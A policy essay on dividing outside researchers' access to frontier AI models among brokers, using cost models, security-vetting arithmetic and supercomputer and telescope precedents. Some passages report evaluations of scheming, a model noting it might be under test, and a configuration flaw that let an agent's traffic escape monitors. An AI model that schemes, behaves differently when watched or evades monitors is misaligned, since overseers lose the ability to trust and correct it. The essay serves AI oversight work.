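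Replication is also worth more when researchers can't show their evidence, because only another team with access, rather than any competent reader, can then look for mistakes. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of that evaluation. In Apollo's pilot, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind its conclusions, according to an Apollo statement that Mowshowitz quotes. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that tensions over publication already threaten the independence of outside evaluations, and that short testing times raise doubts about their findings.

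Such replication seems scarce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers partly on whether outsiders replicate their evaluations, and gives one developer 10% on that criterion because it said only that it "may use" external evaluators. Repeated tests must also be comparable. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), developers sometimes report the same benchmark in different ways, which makes it hard to tell whether two results agree.

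A single broker could also pay for replications, but it would be checking teams it had chosen, and a failed replication would reflect badly on its judgement. A second broker would not have that reason to avoid funding them.

### A register of awards and failures

Researchers would be less likely to repeat work unknowingly if brokers kept a shared register of who has access to which model, what question they are studying and what has already failed. Garner and his colleagues proposed a similar central database of all grant proposals. Brokers could also see from the register where access had already gone, so they could divide the rest about as well as a single broker with the same beliefs.

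Evidence from other fields suggests that a register would prevent some repeats but not most. According to New Things Under the Sun, when the US patent office began to publish applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted the patent, later applications that infringed on pending ones fell by 5–15%. Medical researchers publish openly, yet *A new taxonomy was developed for overlap across 'overviews of systematic reviews'* found that 31% of such overviews from 2000 to 2018 overlapped with others. It recommends that researchers register their plans in advance and explain why another overview is needed.

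Failed experiments would be the most useful entries in the register, since researchers often leave them unpublished, but they would also be the hardest to collect. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has released treat a tester's work and the terms of the agreement as confidential and require written approval for publication. Brokers would therefore need the developer's consent to share this work, which might be easier to get if only brokers could read the register.

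A register could also encourage brokers to imitate one another, which would correlate their choices. The economist Mandler (2011) argues that scientists choosing the projects of highest expected value tend to prefer slight variations on existing work, and that less communication among them can reduce this tendency. There is some historical evidence that separation produces variety. New Things Under the Sun cites research on the First World War, when citations to scientists on the other side fell by 85% and the two sides' subjects diverged. Soviet and American mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. After it, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on the kind of problem that had stumped him for 20 years. He had not learned of the new methods sooner because of the same separation that produced them.

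As a rough comparison using the running example, suppose a register would eliminate all repeats but might also lead the three differing brokers to copy one another and put everything on A. Copying would lower their chance of success from 0.632 to 0.475. If they would otherwise waste a quarter of their access, the register is worth having if the probability of copying is below about 66%. If they would waste only 2.5%, the rate in structural biology, the limit is about 6%.

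Because there is so little waste to prevent, the design of the register matters a great deal. Brokers could rank the proposals they receive before looking at the register, then use it only to check whether someone else is already running the same experiment. Entries could describe the question, method and result but omit scores and reviewers' opinions, which a hesitant broker would be most tempted to copy.

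## When access is spread too thinly

The other main objection to premise 5 is that each award may be too small for a team to finish anything. Brokers can use a register to avoid paying for the same experiment twice, but a register won't solve this problem. How serious the problem is depends on how much of an award a team uses up before its research begins.

### What a team needs before it can start

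An onsite team may need company-managed devices and escorts in sensitive areas, as well as vetting and a supervised workspace, according to Charnock and colleagues. Providing these takes time from the developer's engineers, security staff, lawyers and managers. The burden may be proportionally heavier for the evaluators, since few organisations can do the work and those that can have to take staff off other projects.

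Other industries show what a secure workspace involves. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank must provide a lockable room with workstations, and the inspectors can read the relevant systems but not change them. In patent lawsuits, the other side's experts read source code on secured computers in a lawyer's office, where someone logs each visit and no copies leave the room.

Legal terms must cover what the team may see and publish, how it must handle information, and what happens if a court demands its notes. A US federal court, for example, ordered Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A new team also has to learn the developer's systems. During its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that changing one setting made the company's software mislabel an AI agent's traffic, so the monitors never checked it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious"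 to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and each new team would have to acquire that knowledge for itself.

Not all of this is a fixed cost, since escorts and supervision continue for as long as the team stays.

Researchers may also need permission from their own institution. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) uses the term "authorization gap" for the distance between receiving AI access and being allowed to use it. She examined ten public programmes that give academics access to frontier models or computing power. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not say how long the access lasted. In eight or nine, the public terms did not make clear that a researcher could begin the intended use after the award without further action by the institution. That last count is rough because it comes from two AI-assisted readings that often disagreed on this point.

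Lavinda also describes how a provider awarded her a 25-seat workspace for a scientific team at a US university, where policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data. She received a ticket, but 18 days later she still had no substantive answer. This is a single case, and an answer might have come soon after. But the workspace offered only ordinary use of a model, and a university would probably take longer to review a contract that covered a developer's confidential records. Several brokers with different contracts could each set off a separate review.

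### Twelve units with a fixed cost

The running example has 12 units and odds of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for agendas A, B and C, and so far every unit has gone straight into research. Suppose instead that a team on any agenda uses up $F$ units before it produces anything. An agenda that is right and has $x$ units then succeeds with probability $s(x-F)$.

If $F$ is 3, backing A alone leaves nine useful units and gives a 0.447 chance of success. Backing A and B leaves six, and the best split, about four for A and two for B, gives 0.434. An equal three-way split gives 0.221, because nine of the 12 units are used to get started and each agenda has one useful unit left.

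If $F$ is 1.5, the chance is 0.464 with A alone and 0.549 with the best split between A and B. Adding C lowers it to 0.501 at best.

The fixed cost has a simple effect on the best split. It multiplies the chance that a given agenda is right and fails anyway by $e^{F/4}$, however many agendas the allocator backs. The chances of success are therefore

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A alone:}\quad & 0.5 - 0.025\,e^{F/4}\\
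\text{A and B:}\quad & 0.8 - 0.173\,e^{F/4}\\
\text{A, B and C:}\quad & 1 - 0.343\,e^{F/4}.
\end{aligned}
$$

In each line, the first number is the chance that the right agenda is among those backed, and the rest is the chance that it gets access but fails. Backing more agendas raises the first number but makes the chance of failure grow faster with $F$. The last line holds only while $F$ is below about 2.2, because above that it is not worth giving C any units beyond its fixed cost. Comparing the lines shows that it is best to back all three agendas if $F$ is below about 0.65, A and B if it is between 0.65 and 2.8, and A alone if it is higher.

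| Fixed cost per agenda | A alone | A and B, best split | All three, best split | All three, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.475 | 0.627 | 0.657 | 0.632 |
| 0.5 | 0.472 | 0.604 | 0.611 | 0.583 |
| 1.5 | 0.464 | 0.549 | 0.501 | 0.465 |
| 3 | 0.447 | 0.434 | 0.268 | 0.221 |

The right number of agendas therefore depends on the fixed cost, and brokers that each insist on their own favourite can end up supporting too many. Three brokers with four units each and three different favourites always produce the equal split in the last column. Without a fixed cost, they do better than a single badly overconfident broker. With a fixed cost of 1.5 units, that single broker would put everything on A and do about as well as the three. With a fixed cost of 3, it would do twice as well as them.

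Each of the three brokers can solve this alone only by giving up its favourite and adding its units to another broker's team. Agreeing on A isn't enough, because if each broker still sends its own team, they use up the fixed overhead three times. With an overhead of 3 units per team, that leaves three useful units and a 0.264 chance of success, compared with 0.447 for one broker that sends one team.

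Nobody appears to have published how long it takes to set up a team with deep access, so it is hard to tell which row of the table is realistic. If a unit is one team's work for a month, a fixed cost of 3 units would use up most of Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI, and 1.5 units would use up all of Transluce's six weeks. Those figures seem high for assessors who already know the company but may be about right for a university group that has never worked with a developer.

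### How much access is enough

A team can also have too little access after it has started work. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outsiders who test whether a model could do serious harm.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information they receive | When it might be suitable |
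|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts and read outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 (white-box) | Inspect the internals fully and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

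The length of access matters as well as its depth. Charnock and colleagues' proposal describes arrangements ranging from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Longer access lets evaluators design tests for the particular model, fix faults and rerun them. Apollo and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even at the shallowest level of access, a limit on the number of queries can prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results. Brokers that divide a fixed quota of queries or days among many teams could leave every team with results too noisy to use.

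The three levels are for tests of dangerous capabilities, and some alignment research needs more access than they describe. Apollo Research wants outsiders to carry out "training-run assessments", in which they examine a model's training history and the developer's response to warning signs. A single checkpoint may be too little for this. According to Charnock and colleagues, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be undergoing a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training, a rise that a team with one checkpoint would have missed.

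Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations of scheming (a model covertly working against its developers) may achieve little if evaluators lack the necessary access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four such claims, which closely match the ones Apollo later agreed to check at OpenAI.

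One of the claims is that a model never attempted subversion during internal use. A single transcript could refute this, but even a large sample could not fully confirm it. A team that sees only a small part of the evidence may therefore still find a fault, but it can hardly say that there are none. This may be why METR's short visit to Anthropic produced something useful, while Apollo planned a much larger assessment.

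Apollo's dispute with OpenAI in December 2026 is about this threshold. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the "initial access" the company had intended to give. He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks were continuing. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, wrote in a memo that the access on offer was insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's assignment. EconoTimes reports that Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding, and that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

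The talks were still under way on 5 December, so OpenAI may yet widen Apollo's access. Neither side's account suggests that OpenAI narrowed Apollo's scope because it was hosting three other organisations. The dispute is therefore evidence that an assessment can be too narrow to answer its question, but not that having many teams or brokers causes this.

Many people in the field want both breadth and depth. More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking developers to embed several evaluation organisations across the main areas of risk, each with deep expertise in its own area. Breadth and depth both take up the developer's staff time. A developer that provides only one could give many teams very little access each, or give one team a great deal.

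### Many small grants or a few large ones

Research funders face a similar choice, and most studies of it favour smaller grants. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) compared the grants of Canadian university researchers in three disciplines with their papers and citations over four years. Researchers with more money had only slightly more impact, and those with large grants had less impact per dollar. Increases in a researcher's funding did not predictably increase their impact. Better researchers probably win larger grants, which should make large grants look more effective than they are, so the weak relationship is more convincing.

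In a wider review of 92 papers, *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (2020), Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen also found substantial evidence of stagnant or diminishing returns as grants grew.

These studies support the running example's assumption of diminishing returns, but they provide little evidence about fixed costs. A Canadian professor with a small grant already has a salary, an office and usually a laboratory, so somebody else has paid most of the startup costs. The grant buys additional work, and the first additional work is often the most valuable. A new team at a developer doesn't have these things in place, and a small award may run out before its research begins. The studies are therefore a better guide to how a broker should divide access among teams already inside a developer than to how many new teams it should admit.

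Funders and allocators may also have different aims. A funder that wants many publishable results can split its money into many small grants, while an allocator that needs one working alignment method may have to support a team for long enough to finish it.

### The security risk that each team adds

Every team with access also gives an attacker another way in. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated the risks of different kinds of outside access to closed models in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

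Permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access, because someone who misuses it can remove safety controls or plant a hidden trigger. Permission to send prompts and see evaluation results is the least risky. One team that can alter a model may therefore add more risk than several teams that only query it, so the number of teams with access is a poor measure of risk.

Every kind of access carries some risk, however. Hurel and colleagues warn in particular that stolen login details, and accounts left open after a team has finished, make every other risk worse. Both dangers should grow with the number of teams, since each team brings accounts that somebody must issue, watch and close. A developer may also have little control over a model once it has shared it widely. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including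 its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

The report does not estimate how much risk each extra team adds, and it describes its ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. But a calculation can show how much risk would matter. Suppose each team has the same independent probability $r$ of causing a breach that ends everyone's access before any research succeeds. Without a fixed cost, adding C to A and B raises the chance of success from 0.627 to 0.657, but the third team also multiplies that chance by $1-r$. Adding C is then worthwhile only if $r$ is below about 4.5%. The real limit should be much lower, because this calculation counts only the lost research, and stolen weights could do far more harm.

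Developers can reduce the risk with the controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend, such as screening staff, assessing an evaluator's security before granting access, logging sessions and making credentials expire automatically. Most of these make it more expensive to admit a team. Working onsite is also more secure but more expensive. Charnock and colleagues point out that remote evaluations often expose login details over the internet, whereas a team in a guarded room on company devices can see more sensitive material with less danger of a leak. Requiring strong security for every team therefore raises the fixed cost of admitting each one, which strengthens the case for admitting fewer teams.

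### Whether the fixed cost has to be so high

Defenders of several brokers can reply that teams need not each bear the full overhead. Evaluators could share knowledge as well as standard contracts, and Charnock and colleagues note that many of the arrangements are the same ones a company makes for any new employee. Suppose that the first team in the running example still uses three units but that each later team, with the contract and workspace already in place, uses only one. Backing A alone then gives 0.447, backing A and B gives 0.515, and backing all three gives 0.480, so the best choice is now two agendas rather than one.

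This works only if the brokers accept a common contract, vetting standard and workspace. They would lose little independence, because they could still disagree about which research to support. A permanent team would also avoid repeated set-up, as in US nuclear power, where the regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant. But if the brokers save money mainly by renewing teams that already have access, researchers whose agenda nobody backed at the start will find it harder to get in.

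Some research agendas need so little access that spreading it thinly hardly affects them. Researchers can do much of the work on debate, for example, by sending prompts to strong models and recording the answers. Even checkpoints can take little effort to share. Charnock and colleagues explain that a developer can offer them through the same kind of interface as a released model, and that early pilots could let outsiders write tests for the developer to run.

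Suppose that C needs no set-up while A and B still use three units each on it. The best plan is then to give about 9.3 units to A and 2.7 to C, which succeeds with probability 0.495. Backing A and B gives 0.434, and backing all three gives 0.435. C displaces B although B is more likely to be right, so an allocator should rank agendas by how much access they need as well as by how likely they are to be right. But brokers who want many teams may fill their portfolios with agendas that need little access. Researchers limited to prompts would not have found the mislabelled traffic at Anthropic, for instance.

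The total amount of access may also grow. With a fixed overhead of 3, one extra unit, for a total of 13, makes it better to back A and B together (0.477) than A alone (0.459). With 24 units, backing all three is best, at 0.733. Charnock and colleagues expect demand for embedded assessments to expand the supply of qualified evaluators over time, and report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support for the practice. Several brokers might also win more access from developers than one would, although nobody has tested this.

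However, promised access may not be delivered. According to EconoTimes, Transluce said that its own pilot did not provide anything comparable to the "employee-like" access that Altman had promised. Total access would also have to grow substantially. With a fixed cost of 3, three brokers with different favourites would need about 16 units between them, or about a third more access, to match one broker that puts 12 on A.

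## Arrangements between one broker and many

Every award of access requires deciding whether the team is safe to admit and whether its research deserves the access. Several independent brokers might judge the research better but safety worse. However, different numbers of bodies can make the two decisions, and a funder or developer can also divide access into shares that follow different rules. Supercomputer centres, observatories and some grant-makers already use arrangements between one decider and many.

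### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose a team would leak a model's weights if anyone admitted it, and five brokers each vet it separately. Each has a 0.02 probability of wrongly judging the team safe. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one broker admits it is

$$1-(1-0.02)^5 \approx 0.096,$$

or nearly five times the risk with a single broker.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the general problem of a group in which any member can take a step that affects everybody. Each member estimates the step's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If each member has a probability $p$ of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, somebody in a group of $N$ takes it with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. When the harm is as large as a typical error, a group of four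 has about an even chance of making the mistake. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish and the errors are unbiased, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do it in 1859. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

The same arithmetic favours several brokers when they are judging research, which is why an unconventional project had a 66% chance of acceptance with three independent reviewers and only 30% with one. But a broker that picks a poor project mostly wastes its own share, whereas a broker that admits a thief can cause every other broker to lose access. Independent judgement also helps when choosing research but raises the risk when screening teams. If the five brokers shared a single verdict on 60% of teams and judged the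 rest separately, the risk of admitting the dangerous team would fall from 9.6% to about 5%.

The critical essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that the historical evidence against acting alone is mixed. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed seem to have started much of what people now regard as progress. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. The record is a fair argument for letting a broker back an unpopular agenda, but a much weaker one for letting a broker admit a team that others consider a security risk, because the theft of model weights cannot be reversed.

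Brokers could correct for the curse by being stricter. To bring the combined risk back to 2%, each of the five would have to be wrong only 0.4% of the time. Every broker would need to know roughly how many others there are and trust them to be equally strict. Alternatively, the brokers could decide together. The table compares four rules, assuming that each check also clears a safe team 90% of the time and that mistakes are independent.

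| Rule for admitting a team | Dangerous team gets in | Safe team gets in |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 2% | 90% |
| Any one of five checks | 9.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Majority of five checks | Under 0.01% | 99% |
| All five checks | Almost never | 59% |

A majority vote looks best, but all five bodies would have to vet every team, and in practice they would read the same documents and miss the same things. The last row shows the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because when any member can block a step, the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues observe the same effect in United Nations Security Council vetoes.

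### One security check and several judgements of merit

A simpler remedy is to have several brokers judge merit and one common office check security. Each broker would choose teams for its own share of access, and the office would then check each team's staff, workspace and the kind of access it wanted. A team that failed could not get in through another broker until it had fixed the problem. The dangerous team's chance of getting access would be at most 2%, however many brokers liked its proposal.

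The shared check has to be reliable, because no other check would catch its mistakes. If it were wrong 10% of the time, it would be no safer than five careful brokers checking separately. But one office could afford specialists that five small brokers could not, and it would vet each team only once.

The common office's check would also have to replace the other security checks, because if a broker, the common office and the developer each independently cleared 90% of safe teams, only 73% would pass all three.

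### Keeping the security check out of research

An office that can refuse teams on security grounds can also refuse research that it dislikes, perhaps without noticing. Written rules are one defence against this. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, found that developers' access decisions were often ad hoc and opaque. They propose a grid that pairs groups of users, such as governments, trusted auditors and researchers, with kinds of access, from a chat interface to downloadable weights. For each combination, the developer would test what the model can do with that kind of access, assess the group's skill and resources, and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or withdrawing access.

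An office that followed such a grid would have to judge requests by the kind of team and the kind of access, so it could not easily admit one interpretability team and refuse a similar one. The rules might still favour some agendas, because some interpretability work needs permission to alter a model's internals, the riskiest kind of access in the RUSI ratings, while much debate work needs only prompts. Even an office that applied the rules honestly could therefore refuse most teams on one agenda and hardly any on another. If it shut out agenda A in the running example, the chance of success could not exceed 0.391, the same as for a broker that did not know about A. The office would do less damage if it had to name conditions that would make a request acceptable, such as moving the team onsite, before it could refuse.

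Reviewers can also work without information that might mislead them. Canadian astronomers who want time on the Gemini telescopes submit anonymised proposals to a national committee, according to National Research Council Canada's *Phase I 2026B call for proposals for Canadian access to Gemini*. In an AI access system, merit panels could see the research but not the names, while the security office could see the names, workspace and requested access but not the hypothesis. The separation would be imperfect because a request for training checkpoints reveals a lot about the research. The panels would also lose some evidence of a team's competence.

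Publishing the refusals for each agenda would expose a gross bias, but probably not a moderate one. Suppose the office refused one of ten teams on A and four of ten on C. Even if it treated both agendas alike, a gap at least that large against C would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

A developer running the office would have an obvious reason to call embarrassing research insecure. The federally funded research centres that Liu recommends as outside assessors, in the Federation of American Scientists proposal on Executive Order 14409, would have less reason to protect a developer. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work. But the centres Liu names work for the Department of Defense, which may have its own views on what outsiders should study.

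### How US supercomputers divide their time

The closest working example of several allocators sharing one machine is at the US Department of Energy's leadership computing facilities, Oak Ridge and Argonne, whose largest machines, Frontier and Aurora, are among the most powerful supercomputers in the world. The DOE Office of Science's *Accessing ASCR Facilities* lists three main ways to get time on the facilities' machines, and INCITE (2024), the largest of the programmes, explains how they differ.

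| Programme | Share of time | Who runs it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% | The two computing centres, through a joint committee | Very large projects from any field, whoever funds them |
| ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) | Up to 30% | The department's Office of Science | Risky, valuable research that serves the department's mission |
| Director's discretion | Up to 10% | Each centre's management | Preparation for larger projects, and the centre's own priorities |

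INCITE holds one competition a year. Panels of outside scientists judge the merit of the proposals and meet to rank them. Each proposal has one lead reviewer and two others. Separately, computing experts assess whether a team's software can use the machine well, but a proposal cannot win an award on technical readiness alone. A committee of the centres' directors and senior managers then combines the results, and the department has final approval.

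INCITE received 142 proposals for 2026 and made 75 awards (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026, *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*). The panels considered 88% of the proposals meritorious, so the committee was mostly choosing among good ones, as an access broker would be. It accepted 46% of the new proposals and 19 of the 20 renewals. A system like this can make it much easier to continue an existing project than to start a new one.

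The director's share, the smallest, helps teams prepare for INCITE, the largest. A team that isn't ready for INCITE can use a small award from the director's share to adapt its software and measure its performance, then include the results in its next application. A model developer could keep a similar reserve for vetting and setting up teams that no broker has yet backed.

INCITE also reserves 10% of the available time for researchers who finished their doctorates within the past ten years. The same panels review their applications, but the committee considers them separately. In 2026, 13 of the 37 applicants were successful. The panels rated 33 of the 37 as having high or medium merit, so the reserve did not require lower standards.

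INCITE awards are large enough to be useful. The committee may cut a team's request to fit in more projects, but it tries to leave each project enough time to achieve at least part of its aims. The median project on Frontier got 700,000 node-hours (a node-hour is one hour on one of the machine's 9,856 computers), and Berrill and colleagues estimate that an average award is worth several million dollars.

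Security review is a separate step. In 2008 the NCCS, the centre that runs Oak Ridge's machines, checked every new project for export-control problems and ran an access check on foreign project leaders that could take 15 days or more. Nobody could start until both were complete. The centres also ban some data, such as classified information and personal records. These rules concern people and data, so opinions about the science have little influence on how they are applied.

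The three programmes are only partly independent, though. The centres' directors control the discretionary share and sit on INCITE's awards committee, while the department runs ALCC and approves INCITE's awards. The department has also changed the shares. According to an early account by the DOE Office of Science, INCITE began in 2004 with 10% of the office's computing resources, and the office planned to give it at least 80% of the time at the new leadership facilities. By 2018 its share there was 50%, and a programme to develop the next generation of machines had up to 20%, according to slides from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2018). The shares protect each programme from the others but not from the department, which owns the machines. Brokers would need a contract to get better protection from a developer.

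Nobody appears to have tested whether dividing the time this way produced more varied science than a single programme would have. The example mainly shows that one facility can serve several allocators without admitting every team they want.

### Telescope time and national committees

The two Gemini telescopes, one in each hemisphere, belong to a partnership of countries that share the observing time. The Gemini Observatory first sets aside time for engineering, which took 56 nights, about 30% of the time, at Gemini North in the second half of 2025. The partners divide the rest according to their shares, so they all give up some observing time for engineering before anyone chooses a project.

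At the Gemini Observatory, each country's committee ranks its own applicants and recommends how much time each should get. The observatory then merges the lists into a draft queue, using a fixed procedure that steps through each country's ranking. An international committee settles the combined programme, but it sees only the proposals that the national committees forwarded. A director's pool of 5%, taken from the partners' time, is open to direct applications, according to the Canadian astronomical society, CASCA.

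Merging lists in this way lets separate allocators coordinate without repeating one another's judgements. In the running example, three brokers that know the true odds but not one another's awards succeed with probability 0.604. If they took turns placing one unit at a time, each where it would add most given the units already placed, they would put six units on A, four on B and two on C and succeed with probability 0.657. Taking turns would not help brokers that all overrate A, because it coordinates their choices but does not correct their beliefs.

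National committees also limit applicants' choices. If the Canadian committee rejects a Canadian astronomer's proposal, the astronomer cannot simply send it to another country's committee, so the director's pool is an important second route. Model access would work better if teams could apply to any broker.

Gemini also exchanges time with Subaru, a Japanese telescope. Japanese astronomers who want to use Gemini apply to Subaru's committee, and according to Subaru Telescope, each side independently judges the merit of its community's proposals. Brokers with shares at different developers could make similar exchanges. A broker with access only at Anthropic could then send a team to OpenAI without OpenAI or its usual brokers judging the research. The developers would have to agree, which may be much harder for commercial rivals than for observatories with a shared interest in astronomy.

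### Several evaluators and one donor

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets several evaluators direct one donor's money without a vote. In its method, the S-Process, each evaluator specifies how much good further money would do for each applicant as the grant grows. The donor, Tallinn, similarly specifies how much he wants to defer to each evaluator. Software uses these figures to simulate many ways of delegating the money.

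The S-Process generally favours applicants that at least one evaluator is excited about, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The Charter Cities Institute's entire $119,000 recommendation that year came from one panel, and two evaluators publicly disowned the grant, so a committee that needed everyone's consent would have rejected it.

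The fund's 2025 round can be compared with averaging, because the software includes an artificial evaluator that averages everybody's figures. This evaluator recommended nothing for MIRI, while the Freedom panel gave MIRI $1.56 million. Its largest recommendation was $676,000 for FAR.AI, which received between $10,000 and $170,000 from each of the three human panels. Averaging seems to have favoured an organisation that many liked but nobody strongly backed. The comparison is imperfect, because an organisation that one panel has already funded may need less from anyone else.

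The panels did not have fixed shares, however. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected the Freedom and Fairness panels to recommend between $2 million and $4 million each in 2025, but the Freedom panel recommended $13.99 million and the Fairness panel $1.8 million. This flexibility moves money towards the strongest cases, but a panel with unpopular views can't count on a set budget. Tallinn's beliefs still influence the result through the weight he gives each evaluator.

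Regranting gives evaluators more independence. A donor gives each of several people a budget to award alone, as Manifund did with the four people who gave Timaeus its starting money. Regrantors of model access would often have to combine their shares, as those four did. If setting up a team used three units of access, none of 12 regrantors with one unit each could support a team alone. At least four would have to agree before a team could do one unit of research, which would bring back some of a committee's caution. Regranting therefore suits access that needs little setup, such as large quotas of prompts.

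### Reserving a share by rule or by lot

A developer or funder could leave a single broker in charge but take part of the access out of its hands. In the running example, suppose the broker that is 0.9 sure of A controls six of the 12 units, and a rule divides the other six equally among the three agendas. The broker puts all its units on A, so the totals are 8, 2 and 2, and the chance of success is

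$$0.5\,s(8)+0.3\,s(2)+0.2\,s(2) \approx 0.629.$$

That is well above the 0.529 that the broker achieves with all 12 units, and almost as high as the 0.632 that three brokers favouring different agendas achieve. The next table varies the size of the reserve and the broker's beliefs, assuming the broker knows how the rule divides the reserve.

| Units reserved | Broker knows the true odds | Broker is 0.9 sure of A | Broker is 0.9 sure of C |
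|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.657 | 0.529 | 0.288 |
| 3 | 0.657 | 0.570 | 0.361 |
| 6 | 0.657 | 0.629 | 0.488 |
| 9 | 0.654 | 0.652 | 0.577 |
| 12 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 |

The reserve helps a bad broker a great deal and barely hurts a good one, even at nine units, because a good broker can use its own units to correct the equal split. But reserving half the access is not enough if the broker's favourite is the least likely agenda, since three differing brokers would still do much better, at 0.632 against 0.488. The reserve is a close substitute for several brokers only when the broker is too sure of an agenda that deserves the most access.

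Someone other than the broker has to run the reserve, for the same reason that the broker could not be trusted to cap its own favourite agenda. Whoever runs it also has to decide what counts as a separate agenda and choose a competent team for each.

The best way to use the reserve changes if each team uses up 1.5 units before it produces anything. The 8, 2 and 2 split then succeeds with probability 0.460, slightly worse than putting everything on A, at 0.464. Giving the whole reserve to B would raise the probability to 0.540, and giving it to C would raise it to 0.473. When setting up a team uses up this much, the reserve should probably go to one neglected agenda at a time.

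The reserve could also be allocated by lottery. In a partial lottery, reviewers remove incompetent or unsafe proposals, then draw the winners at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional research. The evidence that lotteries select better research comes mostly from simulations such as Avin's.

If a lottery awards the six reserved units one at a time and each is equally likely to go to A, B or C, the average chance of success in the running example is 0.614. This is a little worse than the equal split because some draws are lopsided. Larger awards make the draws more lopsided and lower the average further, to 0.599 with three awards of two units and 0.547 with a single award of six.

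The mix of applicants matters more than the size of the awards. If 80% of the eligible teams work on A and 10% on each of the others, the one-unit lottery averages 0.528, no better than leaving the overconfident broker in charge of everything. The lottery removes the reviewers' preferences, but its awards still reflect what applicants choose to work on. Randomly drawing an agenda and then a team working on it would avoid this, although someone would again need a list of agendas.

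A lottery, unlike a quota, also lets a broker test its reviewers' judgment. If reviewers score every proposal before the draw, the broker can eventually check whether proposals with high scores did better than those with low ones. A broker that admits only its favourites never learns what the teams it turned down would have achieved. But deep access allows only a handful of teams, so it might take many years to learn much.

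### Four arrangements compared

The last table compares four arrangements on the same assumptions. "Several merit panels" means three panels that each have their own four units and share a security office. "Separate brokers" means three brokers that also vet and set up their own teams. The figures for a wrong prior exclude fixed costs.

The fixed-cost figures assume that the first team uses three units for set-up and that each later team uses one if it shares the first team's contract and workspace, or three if it doesn't. All set-up is deducted before the rest is divided, as engineering time is at Gemini. In this column the single broker favours A, and the panels and separate brokers each favour a different agenda. The security figures give the chance that a dangerous applicant gets in if each check has a 2% chance of missing them.

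Panels and separate brokers offer the same protection against a wrong prior, so the case for full separation depends on whether the common office can be trusted to stay out of research. Separate brokers avoid the risk of that office interfering, but only if the developer has no veto of its own.

| Arrangement | Protection against a wrong prior | Duplication | Fixed cost | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
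| One broker | Weak: 0.529 if 0.9 sure of A, 0.288 if 0.9 sure of C | Lowest, since one body sees every award | 0.447, with one team on A | 2% |
| One broker with half the access reserved | Moderate: 0.629 if 0.9 sure of A, 0.488 if 0.9 sure of C | Low, if the broker sees the reserve's awards | 0.471, with shared set-up | 2% |
| Several merit panels behind one security check | Strong if they differ, at 0.632; weak if all favour A, at 0.475 | Moderate, or low with a shared register | 0.442, with shared set-up | 2%, but the office could block an agenda |
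| Separate brokers | The same as for merit panels | Highest, unless they share a register | 0.221, with separate set-up | Up to 5.9% |
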